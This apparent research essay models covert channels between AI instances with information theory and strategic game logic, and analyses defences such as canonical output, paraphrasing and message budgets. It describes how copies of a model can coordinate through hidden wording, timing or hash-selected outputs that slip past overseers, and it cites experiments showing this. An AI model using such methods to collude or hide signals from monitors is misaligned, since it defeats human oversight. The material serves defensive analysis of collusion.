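# Covert channels between AI instances, modelled as limited communication in games

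## Hidden channels, game structures and what a coalition can force

A covert channel passes information in a way that a system's rules do not provide for or permit. Computer security researchers have dealt with such channels since the early 1970s, mostly as routes by which a program with access to secret data could leak it. The same problem can arise in AI systems. Developers may run several instances of one language model at once, meaning separate running copies with their own inputs and memory, and rely on them to work independently. For example, one instance may write software while another checks it for flaws. If the first can hide a signal in ordinary-looking code comments and the second can read it, the check may be worth very little, and a person reading the comments may notice nothing.

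How much a covert signal between two AI instances matters depends on how much information it can carry and what the instances could do with it. Information theory covers the signal's capacity. To work out what the instances could do, we can use logics of strategic ability, which describe what a group of players can bring about whatever everyone else does. Computer scientists built these logics to check designs in which independent components interact.

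### The service and its bill

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who gives confidential data to a service, a program owned by somebody else. The customer needs the output but does not want the service's owner to learn the data. Lampson called preventing this leak the confinement problem and listed seven ways the data could get out. The service could simply keep the data in memory until its owner calls it, or write them to a file in the owner's directory. A less obvious way uses a lock that stops two programs from opening the same file at once. One program can signal to another by setting the lock, which the other then tests.

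The best-remembered example is a service's bill. The service's owner has to receive a copy, so nobody can cut the connection, and the service can encode customer data in the amount. A service built to leak credit ratings might charge $40.01 for a customer with a bad rating and $40.02 for one with a good rating, and both bills would look ordinary.

Lampson used the word "covert" only for channels that nobody meant to carry information, such as the load that a program puts on the machine, which another program can notice as a slowdown. He classed the bill as a "legitimate" channel. Later usage is wider. *Covert channel detection using Information Theory* (Hélouët and Roumy, 2011) counts as covert any information flow that violates a system's security policy, and describes the typical case as two legal users who cooperate to misuse the system. In this wider sense, the bill is legitimate, but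 the credit rating hidden in its last digit travels over a covert channel. The output of an AI instance is in the same position as the bill, since somebody has to read it.

Total isolation of the service would work, but Lampson judged it quite impractical. Another remedy, which he called masking, lets the customer determine everything that goes into the channel. The customer works out the bill from the owner's published prices, and the service can only accept or reject the job, much as in industrial purchasing. For the load on the machine, the operating system would have to make the program's visible behaviour match the customer's specification, for instance by slowing the program down or adding unnecessary disk traffic. All this may take a lot of resources. Lampson's less demanding alternative, for a customer who can tolerate some leakage, was to limit the channel's capacity. For example,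 a suitably restricted form of bill cuts the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but eliminating it takes much more drastic measures.

A few bits may be harmless, or they may be enough to convey the whole secret. The credit rating in the example above takes only one bit, while identifying a single record takes ten bits if there are 1,024 records and twenty if there are about a million.

### Measuring a channel in bits

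The unit comes from Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. Take a quantity X that can have several values, each value x with probability p(x). Its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

which measures in bits how uncertain an observer is about X before seeing it. Four equally likely bill amounts have an entropy of 2 bits. If the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 instead, the entropy drops to 1.75 bits, because the observer can already make a better guess.

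Now let X be what the sender puts into a channel and Y what comes out. Some uncertainty about X usually remains after the receiver has seen Y; this is the conditional entropy H(X|Y). The difference

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

is the mutual information, the amount that Y reveals about X. The capacity of the channel is the largest value that I(X;Y) can take over all the ways in which the sender might choose X. (This simple form holds when noise affects each use of the channel independently.)

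Suppose the service sends one bit with every bill by making the number of cents odd or even, and that clerical errors change one bill in a hundred from odd to even or the reverse. With odd and even equally likely, H(X) is 1 bit. An owner who sees an odd amount can be 99% sure that the service sent an odd one, which leaves an uncertainty of −(0.99 log₂ 0.99 + 0.01 log₂ 0.01), or about 0.081 bits. The channel therefore carries 0.919 bits per bill, and this is its capacity, because no other mixture of odd and even does better. Shannon used the same error rate in an example where a source sends 1,000 binary symbols a second and 919 bits get through. The rate is lower than 990, even though only about ten symbols in the thousand arrive wrong, because the receiver does not know which ten. If half of all bills came out wrong, the capacity would be zero, although the other half would still be correct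 by chance.

Shannon proved that a sender can transmit at any rate below a channel's capacity with as few errors as desired, but not at any rate above it. The proof relies on coding over long stretches of symbols, so capacity in this sense is a long-run average. This limits its use in safety arguments, because a single bit can do the damage. A service that sends only one bill still gets its one bit across 99 times out of 100, whatever the average over a thousand bills. Other notions of capacity exist for channels that must never fail and for receivers who need only one good guess. The strictest condition is noninterference, which means that one party's actions make no difference to what another party observes.

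Noise is a weaker defence than it looks, for the same reason. Lampson pointed out that if a service's load on the machine has any effect on performance, however small, coding can get the data through, though it may take a very long time.

### Players, states and what each can tell apart

Capacity describes the signal only. What a receiver can do with a signal depends on the rest of the system: which actions are open to it, what it knows already, who might step in. A game structure writes these things down. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman (2002), in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, introduced the version in common use, in which all players choose their actions at once and the joint choice fixes the next state. Players in real systems seldom see the whole state, and Belardinelli, Boureanu and colleagues (2022), in *Model Checking Strategic Abilities in Information-sharing Systems*, give a compact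 definition of a game structure with imperfect information. It consists of

- a set of players, and a set of states, some of them possible starting points;
- for each player a, a set of actions and a rule that fixes which of them are open to a in each state;
- for each player a, an indistinguishability relation ∼ₐ, where s ∼ₐ t means that a cannot tell state s from state t;
- a transition function, which takes a state and one action from every player and returns the next state;
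- a labelling, which marks the basic facts that hold in each state.

A player must also have the same actions available in any two states that it cannot tell apart. Otherwise, it could distinguish the states by their available actions.

In a toy example, the players are two instances, A and B, and an environment. In the opening state, the environment sets the code of a safe to 0 or 1, which leads to state q₀ or q₁ respectively. A can see the code but B cannot, so q₀ ∼_B q₁. B can use the keypad but has only one try. The right digit opens the safe and leads to a state labelled "harm", and the wrong digit locks the safe permanently. For now, A can only wait.

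A strategy is a rule that picks an action for a player in every situation. A player with imperfect information could not follow most such rules. For example, "type 0 in q₀ and 1 in q₁" is a function on states, but B cannot follow it because B cannot tell q₀ from q₁. The definition therefore admits only uniform strategies, which pick the same action in situations the player cannot tell apart. The name comes from the logic literature, and *Uniform Strategies* (2012) notes that game theorists in computer science also call these observation-based strategies. In the toy case, B has two uniform strategies that matter, "type 0" and "type 1".

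"Situation" can mean the current state or the whole history of play, and the choice affects what a coalition can force. *Making Agents' Abilities Explicit* (Zhang, Song and Chen, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of strategy by whether a player sees all or part of the state, and whether it acts on everything it has observed or only on what it observes now. In a variant of the toy case, a display shows B the code for one round and then goes blank before the keypad unlocks. B can type the right digit if it remembers the whole history, but without memory it can't tell the two states apart when the keypad unlocks and has to guess. *Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies* (2013) points out that in many games a coalition has a winning strategy only if it has memory, and studies players with limited memory as a middle course.

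For AI instances, this is a practical modelling decision. An instance that starts afresh at every call has close to no memory, while one that keeps its whole conversation or a file of notes is closer to having full recall. An analyst who assumes no memory when the instances have something closer to full recall may wrongly conclude that a system is safe. Lampson likewise began his rules for confinement by requiring that a confined program keep nothing between calls.

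In their definition with full memory, Belardinelli and colleagues treat two histories as indistinguishable to a player only if they have the same length and their corresponding states look the same to that player. A player with full recall can therefore count rounds. If A could delay an event that B sees, B would notice the delay, so the model would already contain a timing channel.

### One formula for collusion

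Alternating-time temporal logic, or ATL, is a language for statements about what groups of players can achieve in a game structure. A single formula is enough here:

⟨⟨A,B⟩⟩ F harm.

The double brackets mean that the players inside them each have a strategy, and that these strategies together guarantee what follows, whatever all the other players do. F means "eventually" (Alur and colleagues write it as a diamond). The whole formula is an example of coalition ability. A and B, each acting on what it can itself observe, can ensure that harm eventually occurs, whatever anyone else does.

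Alur and colleagues explain the brackets as a contest. In every round, a protagonist chooses the coalition's actions, and then an antagonist chooses everyone else's. The formula is true if the protagonist can always win. With imperfect information, each coalition member's part in the protagonist's plan has to be a uniform strategy.

In the toy case, the formula is false at the opening state because the environment can set the code to 1 if B's strategy is to type 0, and vice versa. If B could see the code, the formula would be true. To be sure of opening the safe, the two instances only need B to learn one bit, which A already knows.

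Collusion resistance is the negation of the formula:

¬⟨⟨A,B⟩⟩ F harm.

It holds when, for every pair of strategies that A and B could follow, some behaviour of the other players keeps harm from ever happening. This is weaker than the name may suggest, because harm can still happen. If the environment sets the code by tossing a fair coin, B opens the safe half the time by typing 0. The formula doesn't capture this risk, because it covers only whether the coalition can force the outcome in every possible play, and plain ATL has no probabilities.

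Zhang and colleagues point out a more awkward problem with the usual definition. It restricts only the coalition's members to what they can see and remember, and lets everyone else act as if they knew the full state and its history. Suppose a human monitor can freeze the keypad for the one round in which B gets its try. The formula is then false even if B knows the code, because some possible behaviour of the monitor stops the harm. Yet the real monitor may have no way of knowing when to act, so a proof of collusion resistance under this definition could depend on the monitor happening to act at the right moment. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by giving every player its own fixed limits on sight and memory. A modeller could also remove the monitor's free choice by writing its actual rule, including its blind spots, into the transition function.

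Whether the formula is true also depends on which starting states count. Suppose the analysis begins after the environment has set the code to 0. From that state, the strategy "type 0" opens the safe. Alur and colleagues count only plays from the actual state, so under their definition the formula is true, although B would have succeeded by luck. Belardinelli and colleagues use the subjective interpretation, under which the strategy must also work from every state that some member of the coalition cannot tell from the actual one. Under that interpretation the formula is false. The subjective interpretation is closer to what people mean by ability, since it requires a plan that the players could know to be good. For a safety claim, Alur and colleagues' definition is more demanding, because a proof that the formula is false must show that the coalition cannot succeed even by a lucky guess.

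### Why copies of one model are a natural case

The formula requires only that A and B have strategies that fit together. It doesn't explain how they come to choose them, and assuming that two strangers would do so is generous. Work on covert channels makes a similar assumption. According to Hélouët and Roumy, it usually takes for granted that both corrupted users know the system perfectly and have agreed beforehand how to encode and decode. Human conspirators would have to meet first to make such an agreement.

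Two instances of one model may not have to agree on a code beforehand. They have the same weights, the numbers fixed by training, so they share the habits and associations that training produced. A signal that seems natural to the sender therefore has a fair chance of seeming natural to the reader. Their inputs are separate, so one may have information to send, such as the contents of a file that the other has not read. In the terms of the game, the two instances share conventions but have different indistinguishability relations.

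Shirnin and Kudelya (2026), in *For Your Eyes Only*, tested how well two isolated instances of the same model can coordinate through shared training alone. One instance received a pair of words, with one marked as the target, and wrote a short description of each. The second instance read the descriptions and had to name the target, so the hidden message was a single bit. Each pair went through the game twice, with the target switched, and counted as a success only if the reader was right both times, so the success rate from guessing would be 25%. In the harder version, the writer had to avoid open hints, and a separate model rejected descriptions that contained any.

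On 300 word pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 91.67% of the time after this filtering. The other six models, all available by May 2026, ranged from 4.67% to 64%. Some of the low scores have little to do with coordination. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, often reached its output limit while deliberating over how to hide the signal, before it had finished its descriptions. So at least one model could do this fairly reliably without being trained to. But both instances were told how the game worked, and the reader knew there was a signal to find. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether instances would use this ability in ordinary work, where nobody has told them to look for a signal.

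There is weaker evidence that shared training is what matters. When Shirnin and Kudelya paired a writer from one model family with a reader from another, success fell to between 40% and 83%, against 100% for copies of the same model. However, they had chosen the 30 word pairs for this test because each of the three models had succeeded on them with its own copy, so the 100% was guaranteed and some fall was to be expected. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports similar evidence for models that handle images as well as text. Agents with similar architectures could partly work out each other's covert language without having shared it, while an overseer model that didn't know such a language was in use did worse. On a standard collection of photographs, the reader's lead over the overseer was 12 percentage points for one model,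 but only 2 for Qwen and 4 for Pixtral. Shared conventions seem to give a real advantage, but nobody has yet established how large it is.

In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) applied Lampson's billing example to a service and an owner that are both learnt agents with shared conventions, and argued that limiting leakage then need not limit harm. In the safe example, where B has a single try, whether a one-bit limit prevents harm depends on the length of the code. If the code is one bit long, a channel that reliably carries one bit from A to B lets them open the safe. If it is twenty bits long, the same channel leaves B with about half a million possibilities, so A and B cannot force the safe open. A defender who follows Lampson's advice and shrinks the channel gets a bound in bits, but collusion resistance is a claim about strategies and outcomes. Can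 a bound on what A can pass to B support a proof that ⟨⟨A,B⟩⟩ F harm is false, and what else would such a proof have to assume?

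## Writing a hidden signal and a defence into the game

Any such proof needs a game that includes the signal. In the safe example, A could only wait, so it had no way to signal B and there was nothing to bound. No single paper shows how to add both a hidden channel of limited size and a defence against it to a game structure, but the parts are standard definitions, and combining them takes only a few additions.

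The example now needs a slightly larger code, which the environment sets to 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability. As before, only A sees the code, and B has one try at the keypad. Before B's try, A's official job is to send B a one-line report that the safe is locked. An overseer reads the report and checks that it is true.

### Open content and hidden choice

A could write "The safe is locked", "The safe's locked", "Safe: locked" or "The safe is shut and locked". An overseer that checks only facts treats these as the same report, but B can tell them apart. A's output therefore combines open content with a hidden choice. The open content is whatever the overseer distinguishes and might act on, here the fact that the safe is locked. The hidden choice is among M variants that the overseer treats as equal but B can tell apart, and here M is 4.

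M depends on the text and on both readers. If the overseer starts to object to contractions, M drops to 3. If B reads its input through a program that ignores capitals and punctuation, variants that differ only in those ways count as one. Some contents allow more variants than others, so a safe bound uses the M of the content that allows the most.

In *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026) built a case in which a message's open content is easy to separate from the rest. A small language model read synthetic incident records and wrote three lines about each, giving a domain, a severity and a short summary. A fixed program used the domain and severity to send the incident along one of 16 routes. The route is the open content, and everything else about the text could vary. To leak a private bit that the routing did not need, the sender drew up to 16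 ordinary responses from the model and sent the first whose hash, a numerical fingerprint of the exact text, ended in that bit. The bit came through in all 8,192 test rounds. Routing accuracy was 98.60%, against 98.90% for a sender that hid nothing. Since the model might have written any of these responses anyway, an overseer that checks messages one at a time has little reason to object. A monitor that knew the selection rule did much better with sixteen messages together than with one, so which messages an overseer treats as equal can depend on how much it remembers.

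Wording is only one possible carrier. *Selection-Invariant Communication Compilers for Privacy-Aware Multi-Agent LLM Workflows* (2026) describes a similar leak in systems whose choice among equivalent message forms depends on a value they should withhold. An attacker who saw only the length of the messages, or counts of their structural elements, still gained information. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) adds timings and tool actions. M has to count combinations of all these. If A can also send its report at once or a second later, and can open two files in either order while B watches, the four wordings become 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 variants. These can carry four bits, so the two-bit bound an analyst would get by counting only wordings does not hold.

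For free text, M is enormous. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) treats a message's covert capacity as proportional to its length in tokens (words or pieces of words) times the entropy of each token given the legitimate task. It estimates several bits per token for typical messages between agents. At three bits per token, a 50-token code comment could carry 150 bits. This is an upper limit that assumes the receiver can decode every choice. Pandey and colleagues' sender got only one bit into each message, but a safety argument has to use the upper limit because another sender could do better.

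The split also misses some signals. The survey describes work by Guo and colleagues in which agents coordinated through the sequence of statements that were all true and individually harmless. An overseer can tell such statements apart, so they count as open content, but it has no reason to object to any of them. If A may report either that the safe is locked or that the room is empty, and both are true, its choice gives B a bit that M does not include. The game therefore has to treat the choice of open content as an action too. With C permitted contents, one output can carry at most log₂(C × M) bits.

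### The hidden choice as an action

Bouyer and Thomasset (2019), in *Nash equilibria in games over graphs equipped with a communication mechanism*, study games in which every player attaches a message, a string of zeros and ones, to each action. Only the player's neighbours in a fixed communication graph see the message, and the next state depends on the actions alone. This is nearly what a hidden signal requires, except that the strings can have any length. The model here adds a cap on their length, although other published games do put numerical bounds on communication within a team. Belardinelli and colleagues take a different approach, in which players can switch each other's view of a fact on or off during play.

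With the cap, A's move in each round is a pair (a, m). The first part is an ordinary action, including the open content of any output. The second is the message action, a number from 1 to M. In the definition of a game structure, players observe states, so the state has to store the latest message. It becomes a pair (s, m), with three rules:

- the next s depends on the ordinary actions, as before, and never on m;
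- B cannot tell (s, m) from (s′, m′) exactly when s ∼_B s′ and m = m′;
- the overseer cannot tell them apart exactly when s ∼_O s′, whatever m and m′ are.

The label "harm" depends only on s, so the only hidden effect of a message action is on what B observes. The message carries at most log₂ M bits, the maximum entropy of a quantity with M possible values. The choice of whether A can read the stored message back affects A's memory, because a stateless instance could use the message as a notepad.

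The example can now be solved for each M. With M = 1, B sees the same thing whatever the code is, so its uniform strategy types one fixed number, which is right with probability 1/4. With M = 2, A's strategy assigns one of two wordings to each code, and B's strategy assigns one number to each wording. B can then type only two different numbers, so it is right for at most two of the four codes, a probability of at most 1/2. The pair reaches 1/2 if A uses one wording for codes 1 and 2 and the other for codes 3 and 4, and B types 1 for the first wording and 3 for the second. With M = 4, each code gets its own wording and B is always right. Random choices don't help, because a random strategy for a single exchange is a mixture of fixed ones and cannot beat the best of them.

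The formula ⟨⟨A,B⟩⟩ F harm is true only for M = 4. With three variants, the pair succeeds three times in four but still fails for at least one code, so a proof of collusion resistance would not distinguish M = 3 from M = 1.

Whether the strategy has to work only from the actual starting state or from every state the coalition considers possible makes no difference here. *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2016) notes that the two interpretations agree if no coalition member confuses the current state with another and the formula contains no nested abilities. Both conditions hold if the analysis starts before the environment sets the code.

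### Budgets and silence

The game state includes a counter that limits how often A can signal. Each message lowers it by one, and at zero A can produce only a neutral, standard output. A player must have the same actions in states it cannot tell apart, so A has to be able to see when the counter has run out. B should see the counter only if the real B would. Otherwise, B would know from a drop in the counter that A had sent something, even if a defence had made the message unreadable.

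Alechina and Logan (2018), in *Resource Logics with a Diminishing Resource*, give a more general form. Each action uses one or more resources, the coalition brackets include a budget, and the formula is true only if the coalition can reach its goal within that budget. Bozzone and Naumov (2021), in *Budget-Constrained Coalition Strategies with Discounting*, include the axiom that a coalition that can maintain a condition on one budget can also do so on a larger one. The same holds for reaching a state of harm, because the coalition doesn't have to use its whole budget. So if A and B cannot force harm with ten messages, they cannot do it with five, and a defender who is unsure of the true limit can check a high estimate.

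Alechina and Logan focus mainly on a resource that every action uses up and nothing replenishes, such as time. Such a resource limits the length of every play, so an algorithm can decide what coalitions with full memory and a partial view can do. This problem is undecidable in general for three or more players. A cap on the total number of rounds has the same effect, but a message counter alone does not, because A can go on acting without sending anything.

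Counting messages is not the same as counting bits. If A can choose when to send, the timing carries information, and so does silence. Suppose A may send at most k messages in T rounds, each in one of M variants. A receiver that remembers everything can distinguish

Σ C(T, j) Mʲ, summed over j from 0 to k,

patterns, where C(T, j) is the number of ways to pick j rounds out of T. One two-variant message in ten rounds may look like a single bit, but it allows 1 + 10 × 2 = 21 patterns, or about 4.4 bits. In the safe example, one such message in two rounds gives five patterns, enough to identify all four codes. The figure of one bit is correct only if A has to send at a fixed time.

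### Two short reports and a receiver that forgets

Suppose the overseer accepts only two wordings, but A writes two reports before B reaches the keypad, each at a set time. A can use the first report to show whether the code is in the lower or the upper pair, and the second to show whether it is odd or even. If B remembers the first report, it can tell all four histories apart and always type the right code. If B starts afresh at every call and sees only the latest report, it can tell only two situations apart when it types, so its best chance of being right is 1/2, the same as with a single one-bit message.

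A has to know which report it is writing, either from memory or from a counter it can see. Otherwise, a fixed rule makes it send the same wording twice, and the second report adds nothing.

"Stateless" can be misleading, because the state of the game can record what happened earlier. Belardinelli, Condurache and colleagues (2022), in *Bisimulations for Verifying Strategic Abilities*, use only strategies without memory, but point out that extra variables in the state can supply memory of any given depth. In one of their examples, a player comes to the same situation twice and has to choose a different action each time, so it needs one bit of memory to tell the visits apart and reach its goal. Similarly, an instance that starts afresh but receives the whole conversation in its prompt sees both reports and types the right code every time.

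Memory can also replace a message. *Comparing variants of strategic ability* (Bulling and Jamroga, 2013) gives an example in which two robots push a carriage around a ring with three positions. Each robot has two positions it cannot tell apart, and there is no channel between them. They can bring the carriage to one particular position and keep it there only if they have memory. One robot pushes for three steps while the other waits, after which both know where the carriage is from what they have seen. A bound on what A sends to B does not limit the information B gains this way.

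Forgetting can raise costs as well. Bozzone and Naumov describe a coalition in which one player steers later expenses towards whichever partner has not yet paid. If that player forgets who paid, the most a partner may have to pay doubles, from 8/9 to 16/9. A budget limit that stops forgetful instances may therefore be too high to stop instances that keep notes.

### Defences as changes to what B sees

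Canonical output is output that a program has converted to one fixed form for each permitted meaning. In the game, a function f maps each variant to the form that B receives, so B can no longer distinguish (s, m) from (s, m′) if f(m) = f(m′). If f turns all four wordings into "Safe: locked", B's chance returns to 1/4. If the program tidies the grammar but keeps the extra word "shut", two forms remain and the chance is 1/2.

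Pandey and colleagues tested a program of this kind. It ran the receiver's own parser on the sender's text and passed on either a fixed string for one of the 16 routes or the word REJECT, so a message could take only 17 values. The receiver's decisions stayed the same because it had never used the rest of the text, while recovery of the hidden bit fell to chance. A sender can still signal by choosing a wrong route, but the route is open content, so anyone who checks it can see the mistake. The method does not work for receivers that need free text.

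The rule about equal actions also restricts merging. If only one wording contains a link that B can open, B can tell that wording from the others by which actions it can take. The program then has to remove the link as well as the difference in wording.

An analyst can also write a defence into the formula and leave the game unchanged. *Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information* (Berthon, Maubert and colleagues, 2018) attaches observations to strategies instead of players. The notation ⟨⟨x⟩⟩ᵒ means that there is a strategy x that depends only on what observation o reveals. An analyst can then compare two defences by checking the same formula twice with a different observation for B.

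Paraphrasing rewrites a message in other words so that its wording no longer depends on the sender's choice. This adds a move between A and B. A chooses m, the paraphraser replaces it with m′, and B sees only m′. If m′ is random and independent of m, B learns nothing from it. If a weaker paraphraser leaves the wording unchanged nine times in ten and otherwise picks one of the four wordings at random, B sees A's original choice with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 1/4 = 0.925, and the pair succeeds with the same probability.

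Plain ATL has no probabilities, so a model in ATL has to make the paraphraser a player outside the coalition, free to choose any wording it might produce. With the weaker paraphraser, ⟨⟨A,B⟩⟩ F harm is then false, because this player could change the wording every time. The system would therefore be certified as collusion-resistant even though the pair succeeds more than nine times in ten. A more cautious model assumes only the changes that the paraphraser always makes. If it always replaces synonyms but never reorders sentences, variants that differ in sentence order remain distinct. If the paraphraser is itself an instance of the same model as A and B, the analyst also has to decide whether to include it in their coalition.

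A monitor that only reads A's messages doesn't affect what B sees or how the game proceeds. It changes the formula only if it can also act, for example by stopping B.

### Why taking information from B cannot help the pair

A defence that only removes information from B should not be able to help the colluders. The proof for the formula ⟨⟨A,B⟩⟩ F harm is short. Let s ∼ t mean that B cannot tell s from t without the defence, and let s ∼′ t mean that B cannot tell them apart with it. Since the defence only removes information, s ∼ t implies s ∼′ t.

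Any strategy for B that is uniform under ∼′ picks the same action in any two states that ∼′ links. These include all the pairs that ∼ links, so the strategy is also uniform under ∼. Every strategy that B has with the defence was therefore available without it. Since nothing else in the game has changed, each pair of strategies for A and B leads to the same plays as before. Any pair that forces harm in the defended game therefore also forces it in the undefended one, so no such defence can enable A and B to force harm if they could not do so before.

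The argument also works for players with full memory, who compare histories state by state. It works under the subjective interpretation too, because a coarser view can only add starting states from which the strategy must succeed. In the safe example with a single report, B's strategies shrink as follows.

| Forms B can tell apart | B's uniform strategies | Best chance of harm | Can the pair force harm? |
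|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 256 | 1 | yes |
| 3 | 64 | 3/4 | no |
| 2 | 16 | 1/2 | no |
| 1 | 4 | 1/4 | no |

The published results behind this argument are about games in general, and applying them to defences is a short inference. In their paper on bisimulations, Belardinelli and colleagues define when one game simulates another for a coalition. They prove that each of the coalition's strategies in the first game then has a counterpart in the second, and that every play the counterpart allows matches a play of the original strategy. Matching each state of the defended game with the same state of the undefended one satisfies their definition. Their theorem covers players without memory. For players with full memory, the conclusion follows directly from Berthon and colleagues' definition of a strategy that depends on an observation.

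This makes it safe to overestimate the channel, so an analyst who is unsure whether B can distinguish two wordings can assume that it can. *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* uses what players could do with perfect information to approximate what they can do without it. If A and B could not force harm even if both saw everything, no hidden channel would let them do so. This test doesn't help in the safe example, because a B that sees everything knows the code and can type it.

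Random paraphrasing requires a probabilistic version of the argument. *Zero-Sum Games involving Teams against Teams* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2022) proves one for games in which one team's loss is the other's gain and the members of each team share a source of random numbers. More information cannot hurt a team in such a game, so noise that only blurs its observations cannot help it. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (2020) reaches the same conclusion for single players. These proofs are harder than the one for ATL because opponents may adjust to what a team knows, even if the team ignores it.

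### Where the argument fails

The proof assumed that the defence changes nothing else in the game, which may be false if the overseer relies on the same messages. Suppose that two wordings get past the overseer, and that A can also choose among four delays before sending, three of them unusual. B notices the delays, but the overseer has a log of sending times and stops B after any unusual delay. A can therefore signal only with the two wordings, and the pair succeeds half the time. Now suppose the defence is a formatting program that fixes the wording but also strips the sending times from the overseer's log. B still notices the delays and the overseer no longer does, so A can use all four and B is right every time. The defence removed the one bit B got from the wording but raised the chance of harm from 1/2 to 1.

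As with the monitor at the keypad, this problem shows up in a model only if the model includes the overseer's actual rule. Formatting B's copy of the message and giving the overseer the original fixes it.

The argument shows that a defence cannot give the pair a new ability, but the same defence may destroy abilities that the developers want to keep. If A and B are supposed to finish a task together, ⟨⟨A,B⟩⟩ F done should stay true, but merging variants can make it false. *Selection-Invariant Communication Compilers for Privacy-Aware Multi-Agent LLM Workflows* reports tests in which canonical output without a further check on usefulness left out fields that the receiver required.

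Negating an ability inside a formula can reverse the conclusion altogether. Suppose B is a checker, and the harm in question is that B can no longer make sure of stopping a faulty program. The formula is

⟨⟨A,B⟩⟩ F ¬⟨⟨B⟩⟩ F stop.

If B sees less, B may lose the inner ability and the whole formula may become true, so the defence causes the harm. The same caution applies to "for all strategies" in Berthon and colleagues' logic, which they define as a double negation of "there is a strategy". For formulas that use a coalition's abilities in both ways, the bisimulation paper guarantees the same answer only if each game simulates the other. A defence that removes useful information will usually fail that condition.

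Nesting causes a separate problem with memory. Bulling and Jamroga point out that in ATL, even players with full memory lose their past observations when the evaluation moves to an inner formula. For example, B knows the code to the safe once A has written two one-bit reports. But the inner formula resets B's memory, so if the state stores only the latest report, the claim that B can then open the safe on its own is false under the subjective interpretation. Storing both reports in the state avoids this.

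The analysis so far covers what A and B can force, but doesn't settle what instances with separate goals will do. For those instances, having less information can make the outcome worse or better. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel describe a game in which two teams guess a hidden number between 0 and 1. Each team is penalised for missing the number and for differing from the other team, except that if the other team hits the number exactly, its penalty is a fixed 2 plus the penalty for its own miss. With no information, both teams guess 1/2, and each has an expected penalty of 1/6. If all players know the number, the stable outcome is that both teams name it and each receives a penalty of 2. So when instances have their own goals and are not simply opponents of everyone else, a defender cannot assume that removing information will reduce the damage.

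## What has been proved about the capacity of hidden channels

In the safe example, the channel's size was easy to see because the game gave A a fixed list of M wordings. Real systems rarely have such a list. Nobody designs a covert channel, so an analyst has to find it in a model of the system and then work out how much information it can carry.

A proof that a system obeys its access rules doesn't rule out covert channels. In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Millen recalls proving that an experimental operating-system kernel, meant to separate data of different security levels, satisfied the standard security model of the time, a set of rules on who may access which data. The kernel's designer then explained that a process handling secret data could still signal to a less privileged one by using up the disk quota, which the other process could detect.

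### Noninterference

Noninterference is stricter because it covers every effect the other party can observe, including a full disk. Goguen and Meseguer defined it formally in 1982, and Mardziel (2007) explains their test in a master's thesis. A does not interfere with B if, for every sequence of actions, B's view at the end stays the same when all of A's actions are deleted and the rest are run from the same starting state.

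This test works only if every action is possible in every state, since otherwise the shortened sequence may not run. In Mardziel's example, one bird makes up a song, a second can only repeat the last note it heard from the first, and a third listens only to the second. When the first bird's notes are deleted, the second seems to repeat notes that nobody sang, and the model needs an artificial error state to handle this.

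In a game structure, the available actions can differ from state to state, so Mardziel compares plays instead of deleting actions. A group of players does not interfere with B if, whenever everyone outside the group makes the same moves in two plays, B cannot tell the final states apart. In the safe example with two wordings, A interferes with B because B can see which wording A sends even when everyone else makes the same moves. If a formatting program converts both wordings to the same one, and A has no other way to affect what B sees, A no longer interferes.

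The definition covers groups because checks on single players can miss a leak. Suppose the second bird has to repeat every note. The singer alone then doesn't interfere with the listener, because it cannot change what the listener hears while the second bird's moves stay the same. The second bird alone doesn't interfere either, because the singer's notes determine everything it does. Yet the two together do interfere. Similarly, a chain of AI instances in which one relays another's output could pass a check on each instance and still carry a signal from one end to the other.

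### Leaks that are not channels

Hélouët and Roumy argue that interference and covert channels are different things. In their account, a covert channel needs two users who cooperate and who can send a message of any length. Interference requires neither. In one of their examples, user u can take a certain action only once, and user v can do nothing until u has taken it. User v therefore learns that u has acted, which counts as interference, but u can never send anything else. In another example, u can signal as often as it likes but always with the same symbol. All v sees is a growing row of identical events, with no way of knowing whether the message is complete. (If the two could measure the time between events, short and long gaps could stand for 0 and 1.)

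Requiring a channel to carry messages of any length makes sense when the concern is a spy copying out a file, but it is too narrow for a safety argument. If the safe has only two possible codes, one signal from A is enough to open it, even if A can never send another. An analyst who looked only for channels in Hélouët and Roumy's sense would miss this leak, but a test for noninterference would find it.

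Their requirement that the users cooperate is more helpful, because it separates signals from coincidences. In another of their systems, a third user r chooses between two actions, and then u and v each perform an action that matches r's choice. From what it observes, v learns an average of a third of a bit about u's behaviour at each step. But u has no choice of action, so it cannot send v anything. Similarly, two AI instances that read the same file may produce matching outputs without communicating, and a test that looked only for correlation would raise a false alarm.

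The deletion test can also miss a real channel. Hélouët and Roumy describe a system in which deleting u's actions doesn't change the range of events v could see. But when u acts, its choice of action determines which event follows, so u can still send a message. Mardziel's version should catch this case in a game structure, since it compares two of u's choices.

### Channels that carry less than one bit

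An obvious fix is to require that the interference can go on forever and can take at least two values. Hélouët and Roumy adapt a definition of this kind from earlier work by Hélouët, Zeitoun and Degorre. Under this definition, a channel exists if u and v have strategies that keep returning the system to encoding states, in which u can choose between two actions whose effects v will always notice and be able to tell apart.

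Hélouët and Roumy then show that this definition misses some channels. In their counterexample, u picks x, y or z, and an intermediary responds with one of two events, chosen at random. Each event that v might see is compatible with exactly two of u's choices. If u picks all three equally often, v starts with log₂ 3 (about 1.585) bits of uncertainty and ends with 1 bit, so each use carries about 0.585 bits. Because any two of u's choices can lead to the same event, there is no encoding state, and no channel exists under the definition. Yet by coding over many uses, u could send any message with as few errors as desired.

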